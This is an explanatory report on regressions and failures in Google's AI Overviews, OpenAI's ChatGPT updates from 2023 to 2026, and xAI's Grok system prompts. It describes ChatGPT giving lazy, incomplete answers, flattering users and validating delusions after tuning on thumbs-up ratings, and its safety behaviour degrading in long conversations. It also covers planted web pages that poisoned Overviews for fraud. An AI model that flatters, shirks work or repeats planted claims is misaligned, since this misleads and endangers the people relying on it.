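She also complained that many of the screenshots were fake. Google had never shown the Overviews people attributed to it about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, or depression.

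Reid said that Google had tested Overviews extensively by trying to make them fail, sampling typical searches and running a trial on part of its search traffic. A sample of typical searches would not have included the one about rocks, because practically nobody had made it before the screenshots spread. Google's tests of Gemini's image generator probably had a similar gap.

However, the rocks answer repeated a failure Google already knew about, because the question falsely assumes that people should eat rocks. In September 2023 Google announced improvements for searches with a false or offensive premise, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Rolls Out Updates To The Search Generative Experience Including Algorithm Improvements* (2023). Google admitted that answers in the Search Generative Experience, the experimental forerunner of Overviews, could appear to validate such premises.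 It had also worked on the problem in featured snippets, the extracts it shows above ordinary results. A search for when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln had produced the correct date of the assassination, and Google said it had since cut the number of snippets it showed for such questions by 40%.

### What Reid changed

Reid wrote that Google does not "simply 'fix' queries one by one" but looks for changes that help with many searches, including new ones. She said it had made more than a dozen, and described these:

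- better detection of nonsensical searches that should not have an Overview, and less use of satire and humour
- less use of posts by ordinary users where they could give misleading advice
- fewer Overviews for kinds of searches where they had not been helpful
- further limits on when Overviews appear for health searches, on top of existing protections for health and news

These changes went beyond correcting particular answers, but she did not describe a new test that later versions would have to pass. They mostly controlled when an Overview appeared and which pages it could use. The model's tendency to treat its sources as accurate was a separate problem.

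Reid also defended the product by saying that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets in Google's tests, though she did not give the rate. She added that Google had found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique searches with an Overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene material, so an Overview could be completely wrong and not be counted.

### Nonsense and planted pages

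Users later found that Overviews would explain made-up idioms, one of several errors mentioned in Futurism's *Dangerous Advice*. Because no web page can explain a saying that someone has just made up, the model presumably invented a meaning based on how sayings usually work. Reid had said the design generally prevented this kind of invention.

By October 2026 Google was handling some nonsense searches better. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, entered random letters and got an Overview saying that the message might be "a typo or random keyboard input". Reid had promised that such searches would not have an Overview, so the fix did not work as announced, but an Overview that only points out a possible typo does little harm. Google still tried to answer some other typos. *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* (MediaPost, 2026) reported that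 in May 2026 people who searched for "ignore" got a response to a command instead of a definition.

Data voids remain a problem because anyone can fill one on purpose. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a test by Thomas Germain, a technology journalist. He published a blog post that ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs and cited a championship that never took place. A day later, when asked for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists, Google listed him first and mentioned the made-up victory. His post was a joke but read as serious, so a satire filter would have had little to detect.

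Google replied that most such examples came from unrealistic searches, much as Reid had said of the rocks. But a fraudster can give someone a reason to make an unusual search. The FBI says an Oregon man planted false material in Overviews to convince women that he was a professional American football player (Dupré, 2026, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*). He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Hardly anyone else would have searched for the name he used, which is probably why a few planted pages were enough.

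### Forum posts

The limit on users' posts in AI Overviews has held up better. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending American searches through Google in March and April 2026. Social networks, forums and video sites supplied 14.2% of the links in the Overviews, compared with 49.9% of those on the first page of results. Reddit accounted for less than 1%. No comparable count exists from May 2024, so some of this difference may predate Reid's fix.

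Other tests found more of this material. The AI start-up Oumi examined 5,380 sources that Overviews cited in answers to factual questions and found that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common. The difference may arise because Overviews cite the two sites more often for obscure facts than for trending searches.

Common Sense Media's *Google Search* tests Reid's promise about misleading advice more directly than a count of links does. The group, which rates technology for families, tested Google between May and July 2026 using accounts registered to children aged 11 and 15. When a tester asked about smoking cannabis immediately after waking every morning, the Overview repeated Reddit users' suggestions about strains and doses, the same kind of failure as the glue advice. It ended with a question about whether the user wanted to cut down or "optimize it for daily productivity".

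### News, dates and mistaken identity

In 2024 Reid said Google aimed not to show Overviews for hard news. Late in 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a story about the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and searched for the date. The Overview stated that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about the mystery surrounding it. Futurism reports that Overviews, like Bing's chatbot in 2023, also could not reliably give the current year.

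Google shows Overviews less often on some sensitive subjects. Xu and colleagues found them on 7.5% of trending searches about politics and 9.6% of those about law and government, compared with 13.7% overall. Google also limits them on news, but the limit does not always hold. The overall rate rose to 32.1% on 2 April 2026, when NASA launched the Artemis II mission and pages were changing quickly.

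Google's AI Overviews also still misread good pages. Reid had promised only general improvements and removals for this fault. When someone asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the Overview linked to the organisation's list of members, which included him, but stated that there was no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that another Overview found the right tourism website but named the wrong river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina.

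A related error is attaching true facts to the wrong person or company, which *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) calls entity conflation. Checking each fact against its source page would not catch this error, because each fact is true of the person or company that page describes. German courts have begun to hold Google responsible for false Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

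### Health answers

In 2025 Google said it set "an even higher bar" for information affecting people's health, money or safety.

In January 2026 The Guardian reported several Overviews that medical experts called wrong or misleading. One included advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat food, the opposite of what doctors recommend. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect", according to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*. Another listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so people with liver disease might have wrongly thought their results were fine. Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that Overviews linked to reputable sources, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian*.

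Google then removed the Overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and a similar question about liver function tests. Gizmodo repeated both searches and found no Overview. But according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, reporters who searched for "LFT reference range", using the common abbreviation for liver function tests, still got one at first. Google told Tom's Guide that it works on broad improvements, and it may have been preparing one, but the removal was a narrow patch of the kind Reid had said Google does not rely on.

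Wider tests suggest that the fault went well beyond the liver questions. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, November 2025) examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. The audit found that the vast majority of Overviews left out basic medical safeguards, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026).

Agnoli and colleagues ran the newest and largest health test in September 2026. They entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations compiled by OpenAI, and got Overviews for 96.4% of them. Any limits Google has set on health searches therefore rarely apply to questions like these. They then used an AI model, GPT-4.1, to grade the answers against criteria that doctors had written for each question.

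The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and lost the rest mostly by leaving things out. For 2,065 of the questions, the doctors had named specific wrong or dangerous claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions made at least one. For example, one doctor's criteria warned against checking a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. However, the Overviews recommended care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of 413 emergency cases.

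HealthBench questions have a median length of 31 words and are longer and harder than most searches, but the main findings held for single questions of 44 words or fewer. Using a model to mark the answers is also less of a concern because GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors slightly more often than doctors agreed with each other.

Overviews did much worse with children's less direct descriptions of a crisis. Common Sense Media identified 214 prompts that clearly called for a hotline or medical referral, and Overviews gave one for 58% of them. Some recommended an eating-disorder helpline that closed in 2023. The limits on health searches have therefore failed, since Google answers dangerous questions it could decline and often fails to refer people who need help.

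### The Oumi study

Oumi made the best-known measurement of AI Overviews' ordinary accuracy, at the request of The New York Times. In October 2025, it ran 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, through Google. It repeated the test in February 2026, after Google had replaced the Gemini 2 model behind Overviews with Gemini 3. Oumi checked the answers with its own model, HallOumi, because there were too many to check by hand.

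Between October and February, the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, and the number of wrong ones fell from roughly 650 to 390. But the share of correct answers that were ungrounded, meaning that the linked pages did not completely support them, rose from 37% to 56%. Answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% of the total to 40%.

Google said the study had "serious holes". Its spokesman, Ned Adriance, said SimpleQA contained errors and did not reflect what people search for. According to Ortiz in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Google also objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another.

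Any errors in SimpleQA would affect the accuracy figures more than the improvement between them, because Oumi used the same questions both times. Where the answer key is wrong, Google would sometimes lose a point for a correct answer, so its true accuracy on these questions may be higher than 91%.

Agnoli and colleagues tested the objection about AI grading in their own study by checking 100 of HallOumi's verdicts by hand. They agreed with 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, people judged that the page supported a statement HallOumi had marked as unsupported. The true share of unsupported answers in Oumi's study was therefore probably below 56%. HallOumi would have been too strict in October as well, so this does not easily explain the increase.

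The objection about unrealistic questions is the strongest. OpenAI required each SimpleQA question to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time, and chose questions that at least one of its older models had answered wrongly. That makes the test harder than a typical search, such as one for a shop's opening hours. But the test also leaves out most of the kinds of searches that went wrong in public, including those about a recent death, those seeking medical advice and those with a false premise. The study provides little evidence about whether Reid's fixes held. Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, called Google's point "somewhat valid" but said outside tests were crucial.

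The Decoder added that the study did not compare Overviews with ordinary search results. People also get wrong answers from websites, so it would be more useful to know whether they end up better informed with an Overview than without one.

### From a percentage to errors per hour

The New York Times reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google processes more than 5 trillion searches a year, which is at least 570 million an hour. If every search had an Overview and 9% of the Overviews were wrong, Google would give about 51 million wrong answers an hour.

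But many searches have no Overview. Xu and colleagues found one on 13.7% of trending searches and on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The table applies those rates to the same 571 million searches. The last column uses an assumed error rate of 3% for Overviews on everyday searches, chosen only to illustrate the effect of easier questions.

| Searches with an Overview | Overviews per hour | Wrong answers per hour at 9% | Wrong answers per hour at 3% |
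|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 571 million | 51 million | 17 million |
| 64.7% | 369 million | 33 million | 11 million |
| 13.7% | 78 million | 7 million | 2.3 million |

The lowest figure for the share of searches with Overviews is probably too low, because half of the trending searches were about sport, where Overviews are rare. According to Common Sense Media, Overviews appear on most American searches. Millions of wrong answers an hour is therefore a reasonable estimate. Tens of millions would require both a high share of searches with Overviews and an error rate close to the one on SimpleQA.

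The errors also vary in seriousness. One Overview in Oumi's test gave the wrong year for when Bob Marley's home became a museum, a mistake unlikely to hurt anyone.

### How much better models helped

The error rate in Oumi's tests fell from 15% to 9% when Google moved AI Overviews to Gemini 3. Google may have changed other parts of the system between the two tests, so the new model may not explain the whole drop. Search seems to have reduced errors more than the model change did. In Google's own test of Gemini 3 without search, 28% of the answers were wrong. If that test was about as hard as Oumi's, search removed about two-thirds of the errors.

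A better model may also explain why fewer links supported the answers. Such a model can answer more questions from its training and then attach a related page. Agnoli and colleagues found evidence consistent with this in their health test, where Overviews without links scored about as well as those with them. They could not rule out other explanations, such as poor advice on the cited pages. After correcting for HallOumi's strictness, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements they could check.

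Xu and colleagues got a much better result, with 89% of claims supported overall and almost 95% in health. They used shorter trending searches and a different checking model, and they counted a claim as supported even if the cited pages backed it only in broad terms. Even in their sample, 2.7% of claims contradicted a cited page. The gap between the two studies suggests that Overviews summarise simple material fairly faithfully and become less reliable as questions get more complicated.

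Reid's fixes to limit sources have held up better than her fixes to limit when an Overview appears. Google can lower a forum's ranking once and affect every later search, but it can withhold an Overview only if it recognises a dangerous or senseless question from its wording. It also has a commercial reason to answer more questions. In 2025 Google said that AI Mode, its conversational version of search, would answer more as the company's confidence grew.

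AI Mode best indicates how a more capable system could handle health searches. It made the necessary referral in 77% of Common Sense Media's cases, compared with 58% for Overviews. In one test, a user searched for extreme weight loss and then asked about a red mark on their knuckles. The Overview suggested eczema or contact dermatitis. AI Mode recognised the mark as a sign of repeated vomiting, connected it with the earlier searches and urged emergency care. AI Mode had the advantage of using the whole session, and Google could make Overviews do this more often.

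Some problems remained even with a better model. When a tester using the 11-year-old's account said they planned to celebrate by smoking cannabis, AI Mode congratulated them and suggested comfort food. Google told Common Sense Media that it had made changes to address some of the prompts in the group's report.

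## ChatGPT behaviour that got worse after updates at OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

Engineers call it a regression when an update meant to improve a product makes some of its behaviour worse. For example, when Google moved AI Overviews to a better model, the answers became more accurate, but the links beneath them supported less of the text. OpenAI updates the models behind ChatGPT often, and its regressions since 2023 have ranged from a few hours of gibberish to an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The company then promised to change how it tests and approves new versions. Its own accounts of later faults give a fair idea of how well those changes worked.

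### Whether GPT-4 declined in 2023

By the summer of 2023 many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got worse. Some suspected the company of weakening it to save computing power, which OpenAI denied. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove the users right. OpenAI offered developers dated versions of its models, so the researchers could ask the March and June versions the same questions. In one test they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version.

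Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, and they ran it again on 500 numbers that were not. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it wasn't. Neither usually did the arithmetic. In one reply, the March version listed 33 possible factors of 19,997 and then said, without testing them, that none divided it. A model that always answers "prime" gets nearly full marks on a list of primes, and its score falls to nearly zero if its usual answer changes to "not prime".

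Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. A model acquires its abilities in the first stage of training, and fine-tuning affects which of them it displays. An ordinary update changes only the fine-tuning, so it can hide an ability without removing it.

Chen and colleagues later revised their paper, mixing 500 primes with 500 other numbers and adding new tests. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

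| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% right | 2.4% right |
| Primes and other numbers | 84.0% right | 51.1% right |
| Programs that worked exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same programs with the surrounding formatting removed | 52% | 70% |
| Following an instruction to put the answer in square brackets | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Answering questions it should have refused | 21% | 5% |
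| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% right | 82.4% right |

The programming results support Narayanan and Kapoor. The June version wrote better programs but wrapped them in formatting marks, although the researchers had asked for only the code. The marks stopped the programs from running.

The mixed test gives less support to Narayanan and Kapoor, who saw no skill at all. If the March version still got about 98% of the primes right, it must also have recognised about 70% of the other numbers to score 84% overall, which is far better than blind guessing. Their own test used only numbers with no factor below 30, which removed the easy cases and probably explains their result. The June version scored 51%, about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. Its replies in the original test averaged 3.8 characters, down from 821, so it had stopped writing out the steps that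 had sometimes helped.

When Chen and colleagues asked one version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, 3% to 7% of its answers changed. Between the March and June versions, 27% changed, which is more than chance can explain.

Whether GPT-4 had "declined" depended on how it was used. People who wanted working code got a better model, but software that passed its replies straight into another program broke. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that frustrated users would take little comfort from hearing that the model still had the ability. OpenAI admitted in a July blog update, quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". It also kept the March version available until at least the summer of 2024, a sensible stopgap that let developers stay on a version they had tested.

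### Laziness and gibberish

Late in 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, refusing requests or giving incomplete answers, particularly to programmers. In posts reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI wrote on 8 December that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change "certainly isn't intentional". It added that perhaps only some prompts had got worse, and that customers and staff might take a long time to notice. If so, the fault had by then been in the model for nearly four weeks.

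OpenAI gave no cause beyond the remark that "model behavior can be unpredictable". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, it described training as an "artisanal, multi-person effort" and said that two runs on the same data can produce models with different writing styles and habits of refusal. Before approving a new version, staff ran it through fixed sets of test questions, then through A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users who get the new version with everyone else's. They then tried to make a "data driven decision". OpenAI used the same procedure to approve the flattering update 16 months later.

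In January 2024 OpenAI released an updated GPT-4 Turbo to developers, "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". By early February Sam Altman was telling users that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). Retraining can fix a fault like this without anyone learning what caused it, which leaves no lesson to apply to the next version.

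On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT started producing nonexistent words and incomplete sentences, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024). A language model writes by choosing numbers that stand for words or word fragments, partly at random from the likely ones. OpenAI explained in *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) that an "optimization to the user experience" had made the software that runs the model give wrong results on some configurations of graphics processors. The model chose slightly wrong numbers, which translated into the wrong words.

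OpenAI announced that it was investigating the problem and, seven minutes later, that it had identified it. ChatGPT was back to normal about seven and a half hours after that. No training was involved, and the fault was obvious to anyone reading the responses. ChatGPT's laziness had been harder to spot because it affected only some requests, and its flattery was harder still because it pleased many of the users who received it.

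### How ratings taught ChatGPT to flatter

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users got by default. Altman announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon posted examples of absurd praise from ChatGPT. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

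OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared four days after the release and said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) compared the second, published on 2 May, to a good postmortem of a service outage, having called the first relatively thin. According to the second post, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

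For example, suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a shop selling umbrellas for dogs, and the model drafts two replies. One is frank about the poor prospects and the other calls the idea brilliant. The main signal, which covers accuracy and usefulness, gives the frank reply 8 out of 10 and the flattering one 5. Users would give the frank reply 5 and the flattering one 9. If the two scores are added, the flattering reply gets 14 and the frank one 13, so training favours the flattering reply.

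| What training rewards | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 60% main signal, 40% user ratings | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| The same mixture, with memory making the flattery more personal | 6.8 | 7.0 |

In the second row, the flattering reply scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6, so the frank reply still wins. In the third, the model has a stored memory that the user has dreamed of opening a shop since losing their job. The flattering reply mentions this, users now rate it 10, and it wins by 0.2. Neither the user ratings nor memory would reverse the order alone. Adding memory without the ratings would leave the scores at 8 and 5, because nothing in the training would reward the extra warmth. Training repeats the comparison over a vast number of replies, so even a small, consistent advantage makes flattery habitual.

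The example probably overstates memory's role. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Why the tests let it through

OpenAI's fixed tests covered mathematics, programming, general chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. In Meta's 2025 failure, by contrast, the company's written rules allowed the bad behaviour.

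The safety tests also missed the problem. The tests that could stop a launch mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, which did not cover people who wanted praise for a bad idea. The tests for hallucination and deception were mainly used to track progress.

A more basic weakness of the A/B test was that OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ratings, so good ratings from the trial users were only weak evidence that it was better. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. A useful check would have had to measure something the training had not rewarded.

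The remaining safeguard was what OpenAI called "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it feels. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. If the employees are right, the testers had noticed the fault that OpenAI later said its tests had missed.

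The reporters also found that the trial version, known internally as HH, had won partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had tracked such figures since early 2023, over some internal objections. They are a poor guide to whether a chatbot is good for people, because a product team that relies on them will count heavy users as successes even if those users are doing badly. In the autumn of 2024 researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

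### The version OpenAI went back to

The rollback took about 24 hours. It restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which OpenAI described as one "with more balanced responses". Altman had just written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and programming.

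The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but not all of it. The trouble had also started before the April update. In March, Altman and other executives received a run of puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no one else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The Times found nearly 50 people who had gone through mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them needed hospital treatment and three died. These cases do not show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, but they do show that the problem was not limited to the April update.

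A sycophancy test would have made the choice of version easier, because OpenAI could have compared HH, GG and earlier versions on it. The company told the Times that it was already working on such a test and that the episode showed it needed to go faster. Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Besides that test and the power to block a launch over personality, OpenAI promised in May to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add an early trial for volunteers in some cases. It also promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and to list their known limitations. OpenAI regretted not announcing the April update properly, although Altman had posted about it and the company's update log had an entry describing "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more intuitive.

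Outsiders can check the promise about limitations against the same log, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Only two entries between the promise and the end of May 2026 have a section on limitations, one for ChatGPT's voice mode and the other for a model called o3-pro, both from June 2025. The entries on later changes to the chatbot's manner describe improvements and list no known drawbacks. OpenAI may have published more about limitations in separate posts, but it had specifically named the lack of detail in its release notes as a fault.

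### Long conversations

On 26 August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules.

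OpenAI should already have known that long conversations could affect a chatbot's behaviour. In February 2023, Microsoft traced some of Sydney's behaviour to long sessions, and Sydney ran on OpenAI's model. The Times reported that the episode had started a discussion inside OpenAI about how such models might manipulate people. But OpenAI's promises of May 2025 did not mention conversation length. A test for flattery that uses short exchanges would miss a model that becomes more agreeable over several hours.

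OpenAI responded in August by having ChatGPT suggest breaks during long sessions. In September, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would also send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October update to GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as the default model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the update reduced answers that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%.

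These gains also show how much was wrong with GPT-5 at its release in August, when OpenAI had already promised to treat behaviour as a reason to block a launch. In conversations that suggested psychosis or mania, the share of desirable responses rose from 27% before the October update to 92% after it, according to *ChatGPT*, an article on the German technology site heise. For signs of emotional dependency, it rose from 50% to 97%, The Decoder reported. OpenAI created some of its test sets for the October release, so those tests could not have blocked GPT-5 in August. Holding GPT-5 back would also have left people with GPT-4o, which by OpenAI's account gave more bad answers in mental health emergencies.

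The Decoder also reported OpenAI's claim that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. Later tests suggest that this was too optimistic. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced that further training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. OpenAI gave no starting scores, but a score can rise by half only if it starts at two-thirds or lower, and by 50 percentage points only if it starts at half or lower. At least a third of the responses in the suicide and self-harm tests had therefore fallen short before the update. OpenAI had deliberately chosen hard cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use would be much lower. The 95% figure from October presumably came from easier tests.

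The May 2026 update also gave ChatGPT short, temporary notes about earlier signs of danger, so that a worrying remark in one conversation could affect its answers in the next. OpenAI had planned for this in August 2025. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI was still describing tests that simulate long mental health conversations as new.

### What outside tests found

Outside researchers mostly tested how ChatGPT handled people in distress. This overlaps with sycophancy, because agreeing with a delusion is one of its most dangerous forms. In October 2025 Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, told the Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. But it could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. The MIT laboratory that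 had worked with OpenAI also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, but GPT-5 still responded badly to users who felt addicted to chatbots.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They used the same model name both times, but OpenAI can update the model behind a name without changing the name, so an outside test can go out of date in weeks. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cautions that neither Kirgis and colleagues nor the other researchers it reviews state how small a change their methods can detect.

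The most persuasive outside evidence that GPT-5 flattered people less may be that many of them missed the flattery.

### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Users attached to the old model protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) said these subscribers had wanted more time to move their work over and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

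That same month, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The company was therefore returning the model to a group that probably included the people most dependent on it. Suddenly withdrawing a model that people rely on emotionally can hurt them too, and most users stayed on GPT-5. But the promise to block launches over behaviour covered new models and not the return of an old one.

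In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to employees who spoke to the Times, he said the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The memo he linked to set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had concluded six months earlier that popularity with users was a poor reason to approve a model.

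OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to developers. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but that figure understates its following because free users couldn't choose it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described another user backlash, partly over its replacement's colder personality.

### Faults after the new checks

The first test of the new safeguards had come within weeks of the flattery episode. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The update was less than a week old and was meant to improve the length of the model's answers. OpenAI had found the problem without a public outcry, but only after people had started using the new version.

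The goblins took much longer. As a remedy for flattery, OpenAI had promised in its first post on the problem to let users choose from several default personalities, since one could not suit 500 million people. "Nerdy" was one of the personalities that followed, and training the model for it introduced the goblins.

OpenAI first clearly saw ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" in November 2025. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked them to include the word. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch. By OpenAI's figures, the Nerdy personality later produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so these were nearly 80 times as frequent per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI found the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The reward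 used to train the Nerdy personality tended to favour goblins and gremlins in 76.2% of the sets of training tasks that staff examined.

The overfamiliarity is a better test of the new launch rule than the goblins are. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI was also trying to win back people who missed GPT-4o's warmth. By the definition used here, the overfamiliarity was a mild repeat failure, because the lesson of May 2025 should have made staff check for it carefully. Something similar happened in March 2026, when OpenAI had to adjust GPT-5.3 Instant again less than two weeks after updating it, to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". The testers who disliked HH had already complained that it was too eager to keep a conversation going.

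Another fault in 2026 was unrelated to training. On 10 January OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at its lower settings, because users preferred faster answers. By mistake it also shortened the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more careful work. It corrected the mistake on 4 February. The release notes first mention the January change in the entry for that day, so users who relied on them would not have known about either reduction until then. In May 2025 OpenAI had promised to announce its changes, even subtle ones.

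The clearest case of a check working before release was GPT-5.5. Employees who tried it in Codex immediately noticed its tendency to mention goblins. OpenAI had said it would take this kind of hands-on testing more seriously, and this time staff acted on what they found by adding an instruction to the Codex prompt.

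## Grok's system prompt failures at xAI, 2025 to 2026

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, launched its chatbot Grok in November 2023, and Musk promoted it as an alternative to rivals he considered left-leaning. People can talk to Grok privately or tag it in a post on X, Musk's social network, where it replies in public. In February, May and July 2025, xAI traced Grok's most embarrassing political answers to changes in its system prompt instructions. The company promised three safeguards after the May episode, but Grok praised Hitler less than eight weeks later.

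### Musk, Trump and misinformation

In February 2025, soon after the release of Grok 3, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X. When they asked to see its reasoning, they found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that a former OpenAI employee who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He also said that Musk had played no part and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

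The employee's change resembled one xAI had just made. Days earlier, Grok had told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called that a "really terrible and bad failure", and xAI patched it. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* (2025) puts the two changes two days apart. A new employee could easily have concluded that adjusting Grok's answers about these two men was part of the job.

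Babuschkin said the episode showed that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users see the prompt and they had found the line. But users could find the line only after it had started affecting answers. xAI fixed the immediate problem but announced no new approval step or test.

Grok did not go back to its old answers. In April, it no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that the company was using fine-tuning or some other control. When someone asked xAI to be open about those controls too, Babuschkin answered, "Good point".

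### South Africa in unrelated replies

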